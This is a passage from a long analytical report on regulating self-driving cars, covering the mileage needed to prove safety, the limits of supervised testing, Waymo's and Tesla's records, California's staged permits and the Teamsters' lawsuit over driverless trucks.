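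The benchmark also depends on who compiles it. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months, which would lower the requirement to 267 million miles. The Council, a safety charity, includes private roads as well as public ones in its counts, according to Land Line's *Driving was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025* (2026). A rule should name the benchmark and the year, or a company and its regulator could argue over tens of millions of miles.

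Comparing a car with human drivers takes far fewer miles when the event is more common. For each type of event, the table gives the distance a car must drive without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse than human drivers. The last three benchmarks are Waymo's figures for human drivers on surface streets in its five main service areas.

| Event | Human benchmark per million miles | Clean miles needed |
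|---|---|---|
| Death (United States, 2025) | 0.011 | 272 million |
| Serious harm | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A rule about serious harm would therefore have to require about 14 million miles without any such harm in cities like these, 280 times the Californian minimum. A start-up with 20 cars could not realistically drive that far, but a large fleet could. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace they would cover 14 million miles in less than a month, and Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in about 16 months.

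### Safe cars that fail the test

A rule can also wrongly reject a car that is safer than human drivers. Suppose a regulator sets the distance so that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark has only a 5% chance of passing. Over that distance, such a car would have three events on average. A car twice as safe would have 1.5 on average, and its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so it would fail nearly four times out of five.

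Even a car ten times as safe would pass only 74% of the time, largely because the test requires a perfect record. If the regulator requires more miles but allows some events, it can pass safe cars much more often without becoming more lenient with dangerous ones.

| Car's true rate | No events allowed | One event allowed, 1.6 times the miles | Twelve events allowed, 6.5 times the miles |
|---|---|---|---|
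| Same as the benchmark | 5% pass | 5% pass | 5% pass |
| Half the benchmark | 22% | 31% | 82% |
| One fifth | 55% | 75% | Over 99% |
| One tenth | 74% | 92% | Over 99% |

Allowing one event adds relatively few miles to the test and gives the safest cars a considerably better chance of passing. To give a car that is only twice as safe as human drivers a good chance, the regulator needs the test in the last column, which requires about 93 million miles for serious harm. A legislator may find it hard to defend a rule that permits twelve serious crashes, even though human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets would be in about 19.

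A rule that requires a perfect record also gives a company near the end of its testing period a strong reason to move its cars to quiet streets or to argue that a crash shouldn't count, because one crash would cancel months of testing. The company has less to gain from either tactic if the rule uses a crash rate instead.

Small improvements are much harder to prove than large ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take their 100 cars about 500 years. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. With the 2025 human death rate, proving a 20% improvement would still take about 11 billion miles.

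They also point out that the death rate for human drivers keeps falling because ordinary cars keep getting safer. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car that was slightly safer than human drivers at the start of its testing might no longer be safer by the end.

### Why supervised miles mislead

All these calculations assume that the car is driving alone, but a supervising driver is there to prevent the crashes that the regulator wants to count.

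With a driver who distrusted it, the hypothetical early car crashed on average once every 100,000 miles, so it had a 61% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. If a regulator took that clean record as grounds for removing the driver, the car would crash about 50 times over the same distance.

A clean safety record under supervision is evidence about the car and driver together. It may justify keeping that arrangement or letting more people use it, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the driver. Finding that out requires studying the times the driver stepped in.

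#### Counting disengagements

The simplest method is to count these disengagements, as California's 2015 draft would have done, and to relax supervision once the number per thousand miles falls low enough.

The disengagement rate depends partly on when drivers decide to take over. Suppose two companies use identical software. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and records 200 disengagements in 100,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely and records 20. The second company appears ten times better, even though its testing is more dangerous. A threshold based on this rate would reward that policy, as well as easy roads and drivers who fail to notice errors.

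Safety claims are also hard to evaluate when companies don't define their terms. When Tesla released version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in November 2026, it claimed a 25-fold improvement in its rate of "critical interventions". It didn't explain what makes an intervention critical or what baseline it used, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

Disengagement counts are better for tracking one company over time, if its roads and its instructions to drivers stay the same. The disengagement records are also useful as a list of incidents to investigate.

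#### Simulating what would have happened

For each incident on the list, the company can work out whether the car would have crashed if the driver had done nothing. Engineers load the recorded positions of everything around the car into a simulator, remove the driver's steering and braking, and let the software keep driving. Google did an early version of this review. According to Fortune, human drivers had prevented Google's cars from causing an accident 13 times by 2016, none of which would be included in a count of actual crashes.

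The regulator can then estimate a rate for the car alone:

*estimated driverless rate = (actual crashes + simulated crashes) ÷ miles*

Suppose a company drives 50,000 supervised miles without a crash, and its drivers take over 40 times. In simulations without the takeovers, three of the 40 cases end in a crash that the police would have recorded. That implies one such crash per 16,700 miles without supervision, 18 times the average rate for human drivers.

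Simulating what would have happened without a takeover depends on guesses about how other people would have reacted. If the driver braked for a pedestrian, the simulator has to predict whether the pedestrian would have stopped, hurried or stepped back had the car kept coming. The company usually owns the simulator and wants the permit, so a regulator should ask for records of every takeover, including those the company judged harmless, and have an independent engineer rerun a sample. Simulation also can't reveal errors that nobody noticed because nothing happened to be in the way.

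#### Near misses

Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. A car can record how often it brakes hard, passes too close to a cyclist or runs a red light, whether or not the driver steps in. These events are common enough to measure over modest distances. If a car has one near miss every 1,000 miles, it will have about 50 in 50,000 miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for precision, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 28%, whereas the same distance provides almost no evidence about serious harm.

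It is hard to show that fewer near misses lead to fewer crashes, and researchers would have to show it for automated cars in particular, which may fail without the warning signs that human drivers give. In Tempe, Uber's software didn't begin to slow the car until a fifth of a second before impact, so a count of hard braking would not have revealed the danger. A measure based on the distance to the pedestrian would have detected it better. Several near-miss measures together can reasonably justify keeping supervision in place for longer, but they are weak evidence for reducing it.

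### When the software changes

Developers keep changing the software, so part of any long safety record covers versions no longer in use. A start-up that runs 20 cars for 100 miles a day each and releases a major update every three months will drive about 180,000 miles on each version. Even with no crashes in those miles, the rule of three excludes only rates above one crash per 60,000 miles, which is five times the human average rate. If the count restarts with every version, the company can never accumulate enough miles to pass.

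If the mile count never restarts after a software update, the company can pass using miles driven by earlier software. Updates normally improve a car, but they can introduce a new fault or fail to fix an old one. Waymo's June recall, for instance, didn't end its cars' problems in freeway construction zones.

A sensible rule would let miles driven with earlier versions count if the company shows that the new version performs at least as well on a fixed set of recorded situations, including every earlier failure. The count should restart when the company changes the sensors or moves to faster or different roads. Waymo says it tests each new release against set criteria and supports the process with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use. A safety case can cover things that mileage can't, such as what the car does when a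 sensor fails, but the company writes it, so someone independent has to check it for errors and omissions.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the best record for testing these ideas, because most of the objections to supervised miles don't apply to it. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company compares them with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, counting crashes regardless of fault. The figures below are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

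| Crashes involving | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small count, so it could be high or low by chance. Its standard 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which means the true reduction in serious harm is probably between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement.

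The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Waymo's researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, is smaller, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures, but no journal has reviewed those figures. The company publishes the underlying crash list and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

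#### How far the benchmarks can bend

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on estimates of how often human drivers crash, but no plausible correction to those estimates would remove it. The injury benchmark is adjusted upward because the police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-harm benchmark has no such adjustment. Waymo also weights its benchmarks towards the busier districts where its cars drive most, but its overall rate of serious harm is about a tenth of the benchmark for Phoenix, the safest of the five cities.

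The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, but beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Insurance data indicate that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. In a study of 25 million miles that Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

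Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%. The published totals don't show how many of these involved another driver hitting the Waymo from behind. If most did, counting only the crashes where the Waymo was at fault would make the company's record look even better, but it would also hide any tendency of its cars to stop where other drivers don't expect it.

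#### What the record leaves open

The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate for 2025, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, barely enough for the rule of three to be useful. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also question what the data can show about catastrophic crashes and note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand.

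The published comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them, and it covers five cities that get hardly any snow. California's freeway ban is consistent with the city record, because a car can be excellent on surface streets and still mishandle a freeway construction zone at 65 mph.

Remote staff help the cars in unusual situations, so the results reflect the performance of the cars and staff together. Another company with fewer or less capable remote staff could not rely on these results, even if it bought the same vehicles.

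In a September 2026 post, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is an estimate, calculated by subtracting Waymo's crashes from the benchmark, so nobody can identify the people involved. Still, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries, and on surface streets in these cities it is strong enough that requiring a supervising driver in those cars would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

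But regulators did not have this evidence when they first let Waymo remove the driver. Waymo could collect driverless miles only after getting that permission, so California and other states had to rely on supervised testing, simulation and the company's assurances. They will face the same problem with the next company that applies.

### Tesla's supervised record

Tesla publishes even more impressive mileage for FSD, but a person was watching the car for nearly all of it. In October 2026, Tesla reported one major collision every 6.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver. On that basis, it advertises FSD as nine times safer than a human.

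Tesla's report contains a better comparison. Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features on go 2.0 million miles between major collisions, three times as far as the average driver. Only the remaining factor of three could come from FSD, and some of that may come from differences in where and when people switch it on.

Reuters examined Tesla's earlier claims in May 2026, and researchers told the agency that Tesla was exaggerating (Kirkham, 2026, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data*). Tesla had compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a national rate that included much milder crashes. It had also compared its fairly new cars with an American fleet that is much older on average.

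Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, raised the findings in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They wrote that the milder crashes were those in which a vehicle had to be towed away, and that federal data on airbag deployments were available for a direct comparison. They also made two objections about which crashes Tesla counts.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over, loses control and hits another car eight seconds later. NHTSA's order would require a report, but Tesla's statistics would not count the crash against FSD. However, a 30-second window will also include some crashes that the software had nothing to do with. Tesla's October report still used five seconds.

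The other objection is that Tesla relies on cars to send in their own data. A crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications may not be counted, so the missing crashes are likely to be among the worst. The letter doesn't estimate how many are missing.

The senators' letter relies heavily on the Reuters investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings. It also repeats accounts from former Tesla employees who labelled video from the cars, including footage of near misses with children. These accounts are a reason to investigate, but they don't include the number of miles driven, so they can't establish a rate. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the letter, and NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

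Nobody outside Tesla can settle the dispute, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. The agency collects crash reports to detect defects early, not to rank companies. The senators want it to collect mileage, road type and crash severity, as well as reports of incidents that don't involve a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Before relaxing supervision because of a company's safety record, a regulator needs at least the mileage and road type, and should require the company to supply both as a condition of its application.

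Even if every objection is wrong and FSD with a driver is nine times safer than the average person, that would be a good reason to let people use FSD while they watch the road. It would not show that they could stop watching, because the drivers may have prevented thousands of crashes that don't appear in the figures. To show that drivers could stop watching, Tesla would have to publish what its drivers corrected and what would have happened if they hadn't, or build up a record from cars with nobody supervising.

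### The case against waiting

High standards of proof take longer to meet, and human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, made this point at a symposium in 2016, noting that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves tried to measure the harm from waiting for safer automated cars. They built a computer model, documented in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), and ran it under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly automated cars would spread and improve. One policy let the public use the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the alternatives waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

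The early start saved more lives over 30 years under every set of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the possible saving in the hundreds of thousands. Over 15 years, the early start saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The early start does better because slightly safer cars save a few lives straight away, and because putting more cars on the road gives developers more experience, so the cars improve sooner.

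The second reason matters most, as rough arithmetic shows. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 370 lives a year if they were 10% safer and about 3,300 if they were 90% safer. A one-year delay in reaching the safer cars would therefore cancel nine years of benefit from the less safe ones. Starting early is clearly right if it makes the safer cars available sooner, but it could be wrong if an early series of deaths led the public to reject the technology or governments to ban it for several years.

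The early policy also has a practical problem, because it assumes that somebody knows when a car is 10% safer than human drivers. By the formula in Kalra's own earlier paper, *Driving to Safety*, showing a 10% advantage in deaths with the same confidence and power as before would take about 51 billion miles. No regulator will have that evidence before the public starts using the cars. A car that looks 10% safer on the available data may well be 20% more dangerous, and the model's estimate of lives saved doesn't apply to that car.

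This means a regulator can't follow RAND's advice simply by writing "10% safer" into a rule, though it doesn't justify demanding near-certainty. A more practical threshold would require far fewer airbag deployments, reported injuries and other events common enough to measure than human drivers have, and no sign of higher rates of serious harm. A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers would often fail this test, and some people would die as a result. The number of deaths would be small while the fleet is small, and the regulator could lower the threshold as evidence about deaths came in.

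RAND's argument is also about when the public should have automated cars, which is a separate question from when to remove the supervising driver. A developer whose car isn't ready to drive alone can still gain experience with trained staff at the wheel and learn from every error they correct. Keeping the driver for another year makes each mile more expensive and delays some of the benefits, chiefly for people who can't drive. But the software can still improve during that time, so waiting probably does less harm than a comparison between early release and no release would suggest.

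## Relaxing supervision in stages

Regulators can remove the supervising driver in stages, as governments already do when they license young people. Each stage can then supply evidence for the next, and a mistaken approval affects only a few cars. Regulators who remove the driver in one step have to rely on evidence from supervised driving.

### Graduated licensing

New Zealand introduced graduated licensing in 1987, and every American state now has some form of it. A teenager first drives with a licensed adult in the car. After several months and a road test, an intermediate licence allows the teenager to drive alone, but usually not late at night or with a car full of friends. A full licence later removes those limits.

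There is good evidence that graduated licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. A 2011 Cochrane review of 34 studies found that crashes fell wherever governments had adopted it. Crashes per person among 16-year-olds fell by a median of about 15% in the first year, partly because teenagers drove less.

In a 2011 study in *JAMA*, Scott Masten and colleagues found that American states with the strongest programmes had 26% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16-year-old drivers than states with none, but 12% more among 18-year-olds. One possible reason for the higher rate among 18-year-olds is that some teenagers wait until 18, when most states' limits no longer apply, and then start driving alone with little practice. A company can similarly avoid a staged rule by calling its system driver assistance or by moving to a state without stages.

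A 2018 study of 90 teenagers in Virginia, led by Pnina Gershon, found that they were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months of driving alone as in their last three months with an adult. Perhaps the adults had been preventing mistakes, or perhaps the teenagers took more risks once alone. Software doesn't take more risks because it is unsupervised, but a supervising driver does prevent some of its mistakes. The limits on unsupervised driving should therefore be tightest at the start.

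#### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a teenager who has passed a road test, a self-driving car can start driving differently overnight because of a software update. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes one such change to Tesla's FSD. After some errors, the software now keeps trying to recover by itself instead of immediately handing control to the driver. This reduces handovers and may well make the car better. But it also changes how the car fails, so a regulator who approved the earlier version can't assume that the approval is still appropriate.

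Teenagers also make their mistakes separately, whereas cars running the same software share its faults. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous error once in every 10,000 trips. A teenager who made the error at that rate, driving two trips a day, would make it about once in 14 years. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each making 20 trips a day, would make it twice a day. With ten cars, it would happen about once every 50 days, which gives engineers a chance to find the fault before it hurts many people. A staged rule for self-driving cars therefore needs a limit on fleet size, which has no equivalent in graduated licensing.

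Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct an error in every car, whereas each teenager has to learn separately. But software doesn't improve just because time passes, so a rule that ends supervision after 12 months, as Kansas's does, copies the least useful part of graduated licensing.

### California's three permits

Since 2018, California has had separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and deployment (public use). The April 2026 rules require companies to complete these phases in order and set a minimum distance for each, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. Before the first phase, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the developer to test the car in controlled conditions that imitate the roads it will use.

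| Requirement | Light vehicles | Heavy goods vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Total before driverless deployment | 100,000 miles | 1,000,000 miles |
| Further testing for a major change after deployment | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Light vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per phase. Truck developers may count miles driven in other states if they supply the reports California requires, but Covington calculates that at least 200,000 of the million miles must be driven in California.

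The required test distances for light vehicles are short. A start-up running 20 cars for 100 miles a day each would finish a phase's 50,000 miles in 25 days. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025, or about 50,000 miles every two days. The test miles must cover all the conditions in which the car is intended to operate, but the rules don't specify how many miles to drive in each. A company could apparently drive most of them on quiet streets and only a few on freeways.

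Since a short clean record proves little, the evidence of safety must come mostly from the safety case. It has 14 elements, including the expected size of the fleet, how the developer tests the software, and how it investigates incidents. Four apply only once the driver is gone: the car's operating limits, remote operations, dealings with police and firefighters, and misuse by passengers. For remote operations, the developer must give the average and maximum delay in communication between the car and its remote staff. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review the safety case. Covington notes that some commenters thought this went beyond the industry's definition of a safety case, but the department rejected the objection.

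Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the car doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. The developer must submit its mileage, crash reports and records of hard braking, and, for Level 4 cars, reports of vehicles that got stuck in traffic lanes. But the deployment rules set no crash rate above which an application fails. Officials can therefore use their judgment in unusual cases, but neither the company nor the public can predict the decision.

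The rules also let a Level 3 car skip the driverless phase, because it always needs someone in the driver's seat. Its developer can therefore sell it after 50,000 miles with trained test drivers, half the total for a driverless car, even though the person who then has to take over is an ordinary owner who may have been reading.

#### Changes that need new approval

A company with a deployment permit must get new approval for seven kinds of change, according to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

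- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

Each change on the list needs the state's approval, which requires an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, 25,000 more test miles. Software updates aren't on the list, so a company can replace the software that drives the car without approval if nothing on the list changes, even though it needs approval to add Sunday service. The speed threshold is also loose enough that raising the limit from 35 to 50 mph needs no approval by itself, although a car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 50 mph.

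The developer should at least have to notify the DMV of updates that change how the car drives, but the DMV should not have to approve every update, because that would delay repairs to dangerous faults.

#### Moving back

The DMV can also restrict a permit it has already granted, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It can limit the speeds and weather in which the cars may drive, or require a test driver in the car again. It can immediately suspend a permit if the company has misrepresented safety information, and can also do so for any cars under an open federal recall of their driving software.

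To have a restriction lifted, the company must explain with data how it corrected the problem. The rules don't require it to complete a set number of supervised miles first. That is reasonable after a minor fault, but after a serious one, a regulator should want to see the correction work on the road with a person at the wheel.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, went back a stage in August 2023. After one of its driverless cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet there. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

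On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in the city, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it legally returned to the first stage. This restriction was appropriate to the fault, because a safety driver would probably have known that someone was under the car and kept it stopped.

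The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging when it first showed officials video of the crash. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had told officials what happened after the first impact. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

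Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped all its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. It resumed some supervised driving in 2024 but never brought back its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it that December. The business was also very expensive, so the loss of the permits doesn't explain all of this. But the case is a good reason to send a company back to an earlier stage for concealing a crash, whatever caused the crash. Every later stage depends on the company's own reports, and a regulator who can't trust them has no basis for letting the cars drive alone.

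### How Waymo removed its drivers

Waymo began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, after about 3.5 million miles of testing on public roads. At first an employee sat in the back and could make the car pull over but not steer it. When the company opened a paid service around Phoenix in December 2018, it used safety drivers again. It offered driverless rides to a small group of customers from 2019 and to the general public from October 2020.

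Waymo published its Phoenix record that month. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one up to September 2020. The company listed 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of them only in simulations of what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. Regulators should ask for this kind of evidence before they approve driverless testing, although Waymo produced it after its driverless testing had started.

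The company repeated similar steps in new places. In San Francisco, it carried employees in driverless cars in 2022 and could charge the public for driverless rides at any hour from August 2023. On freeways, it started with employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and began carrying the public in November 2025. Slow expansion limits the harm from a fault, but it didn't prevent the failures in construction zones that led to California's freeway ban.

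### Tesla in Austin

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with the driver's seat empty and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. The monitor could stop the car but couldn't reach the pedals, so California wouldn't count such a person as a test driver. When Tesla added freeway trips in September 2025, it put the monitor behind the wheel for those trips.

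Tesla tested cars without a monitor in December 2025, and in January 2026 Elon Musk announced rides for customers with "no safety monitor in the car". This was true, but Hurd reports that staff were following in other cars. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, nobody had officially confirmed the purpose of these cars, though the people in them may have been able to intervene remotely. Passengers couldn't take over, because the software reportedly ignored anyone who turned the steering wheel. Only a few of Tesla's cars ran without a monitor at first.

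| Person | Position | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at Waymo | Driver's seat | Steering, brakes and accelerator |
| Waymo employee in 2017 | Back seat | Could make the car pull over |
| Tesla monitor from June 2025 | Passenger seat | Could stop the car |
| Tesla monitor on freeways from September 2025 | Driver's seat | Steering, brakes and accelerator |
| Tesla staff in January 2026 | Following car | Unconfirmed |

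A rule that only requires a "safety monitor" could cover any of these people, though they give very different protection. Someone in a following car can watch for trouble and help after a crash, but can't prevent one without a remote link. The rule should therefore name the controls the monitor must be able to reach.

Tesla widened its unsupervised operation later in 2026, announcing in June that it covered the whole Austin area. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) put its fleet there at roughly 50 vehicles, compared with more than 250 for Waymo. In August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors. According to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), the evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website whose creator spoke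 to The Verge. The public shouldn't have to rely on such a website to learn whether anyone is supervising the cars around them.

In *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, James (2026) reports that on 3 September Tesla claimed more than one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers would have about four injury crashes over a million city miles, but only about a one-in-five chance of a crash causing serious harm. Tesla's total is therefore large enough for a first estimate of its injury crash rate, but far too small to estimate its rate of serious harm. The total also doesn't show how many of those miles were driven with a staff car following.

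Tesla went from its first customer rides without a monitor to an apparently unmonitored Austin fleet in about seven months, much faster than Waymo did in Phoenix. The technology had improved since 2017, so the speed alone doesn't show that Tesla was careless. But Tesla has published much less evidence for each step than Waymo, which makes its decisions harder to defend.

### Private owners

Tesla has also promised for years that owners will be able to stop watching the road. Its forecasts have moved repeatedly.

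| Date of forecast | What Tesla expected |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, mostly owners' cars |
| April 2025 | Unsupervised driving in personal cars by the end of 2025 |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving for customers "probably" in the last quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | The first customers' cars joining the Robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027 |

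The last forecast concerns cars that owners lend to Tesla's taxi service, which isn't the same as letting owners sleep while their cars drive them. Even with version 15 of FSD, drivers still have to watch the road. Missing a date is much better than releasing a system too early. But legislators shouldn't base a timetable on such forecasts, or end supervision of a system because its maker has already sold it.

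China has been more cautious with private buyers. In December 2025, its industry ministry issued the country's first permits for Level 3 cars, covering one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a BAIC brand. On specified roads, the Changan could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Companies linked to the two manufacturers, rather than private owners, were to operate the cars first.

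There are strong reasons to relax the supervising-driver requirement for fleets first. A fleet operator can keep its cars on roads it knows, clean the sensors every night, and take every car off the road within minutes. It knows how far the cars have driven and can send someone when one gets stuck. A private owner may drive into a snowstorm with a dirty camera, put off a repair, or sell the car to someone who has never read the manual.

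California's rules give private cars some of the advantages of fleet cars. A manufacturer must plan how to teach buyers, including second-hand buyers, the system's limits. It must also keep the automation switched off on an owner's car until the latest safety updates are installed. However, the rules don't provide anyone to inspect the sensors.

Starting with fleets can delay access outside dense cities, which robotaxi companies serve first. A blind person in a small town may wait years for a service that a private car could provide sooner. If a car has a long driverless record in a fleet and can block trips outside the same limits, the case for withholding it from private buyers is weak.

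### The federal programme that never started

The federal government nearly had its own stages under AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA had proposed. Companies would have reported more about their automated cars in exchange for possible exemptions from federal vehicle standards. The programme would have treated cars that rely on a person as a fallback separately from those that don't, and independent assessors would have examined companies' safety work.

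NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), the agency expected few companies to take part, because industry groups had told it that the reporting would cost them more than the programme was worth. The National Safety Council wanted participation to be mandatory. NHTSA decided against both easing the programme's demands and making it mandatory, and argued that it was already removing unnecessary barriers in other ways.

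States therefore still set the stages, and a company can choose where to begin. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles. Cannon (2026) reported in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that the bill had gone to a House subcommittee in February.

### Keeping a person in the truck

The sharpest opposition to California's stages comes from people who don't want trucks to reach the last one. In 2023 the state legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the industry, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

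The 2023 bill was in effect a staged rule with a very long first stage. It would have required the DMV to report on the safety of these trucks after at least five years of testing, and the legislature could then have considered removing the operator requirement.

Teamsters California, a union representing 250,000 workers, sued the DMV on 5 August 2026. Speaking to the Los Angeles Times, its co-chair, Peter Finn, pointed to Waymo cars that had blocked first responders and stalled during a blackout in San Francisco, and warned of "26,000 pounds barreling down the highways at 65 miles per hour" (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters’ lawsuit says*, 2026). He is right to raise weight, since a failure that would only make a small car block a street could kill several people if it happened in a truck. But this supports stricter tests for trucks more directly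 than a permanent operator, who may struggle to stay alert on a long, uneventful motorway.

After the truck has stopped, a person aboard could put out warning triangles, check a burst tyre or talk to the police. None of these tasks requires watching the road during the drive. If they are the reason for having someone aboard, the law should require someone to reach a stopped truck within a set time and let the company decide whether that person rides in it.

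The union also has an interest in protecting jobs. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that, according to the union's complaint, self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers. Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) gives the union's figure as around 400,000 people, while the Los Angeles Times reports that the state has more than 130,000 freight drivers. The figures may count different groups. Legislators may reasonably want to protect drivers from a sudden loss of work, but they should do so openly, because no safety record could satisfy a safety rule written to save jobs.

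The lawsuit is mainly about procedure. California agencies must do a full economic assessment of any rule that would cost or benefit the state by more than $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated a cost of $5.8 million, while the union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, mostly from investment by truck companies. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that calling the decision too fast was "a bit of a revisionist history", because it had followed more than a year of proposals and hearings. His point doesn't settle the legal question, because a long process can still omit a required study.

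The union wants the court to set aside all of the amended regulations. If it succeeds, the ruling could void the new mileage minimums for cars as well as the permission for trucks. Meanwhile, the DMV has begun approving companies to test heavy trucks. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

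### Whether staged mileage is arbitrary

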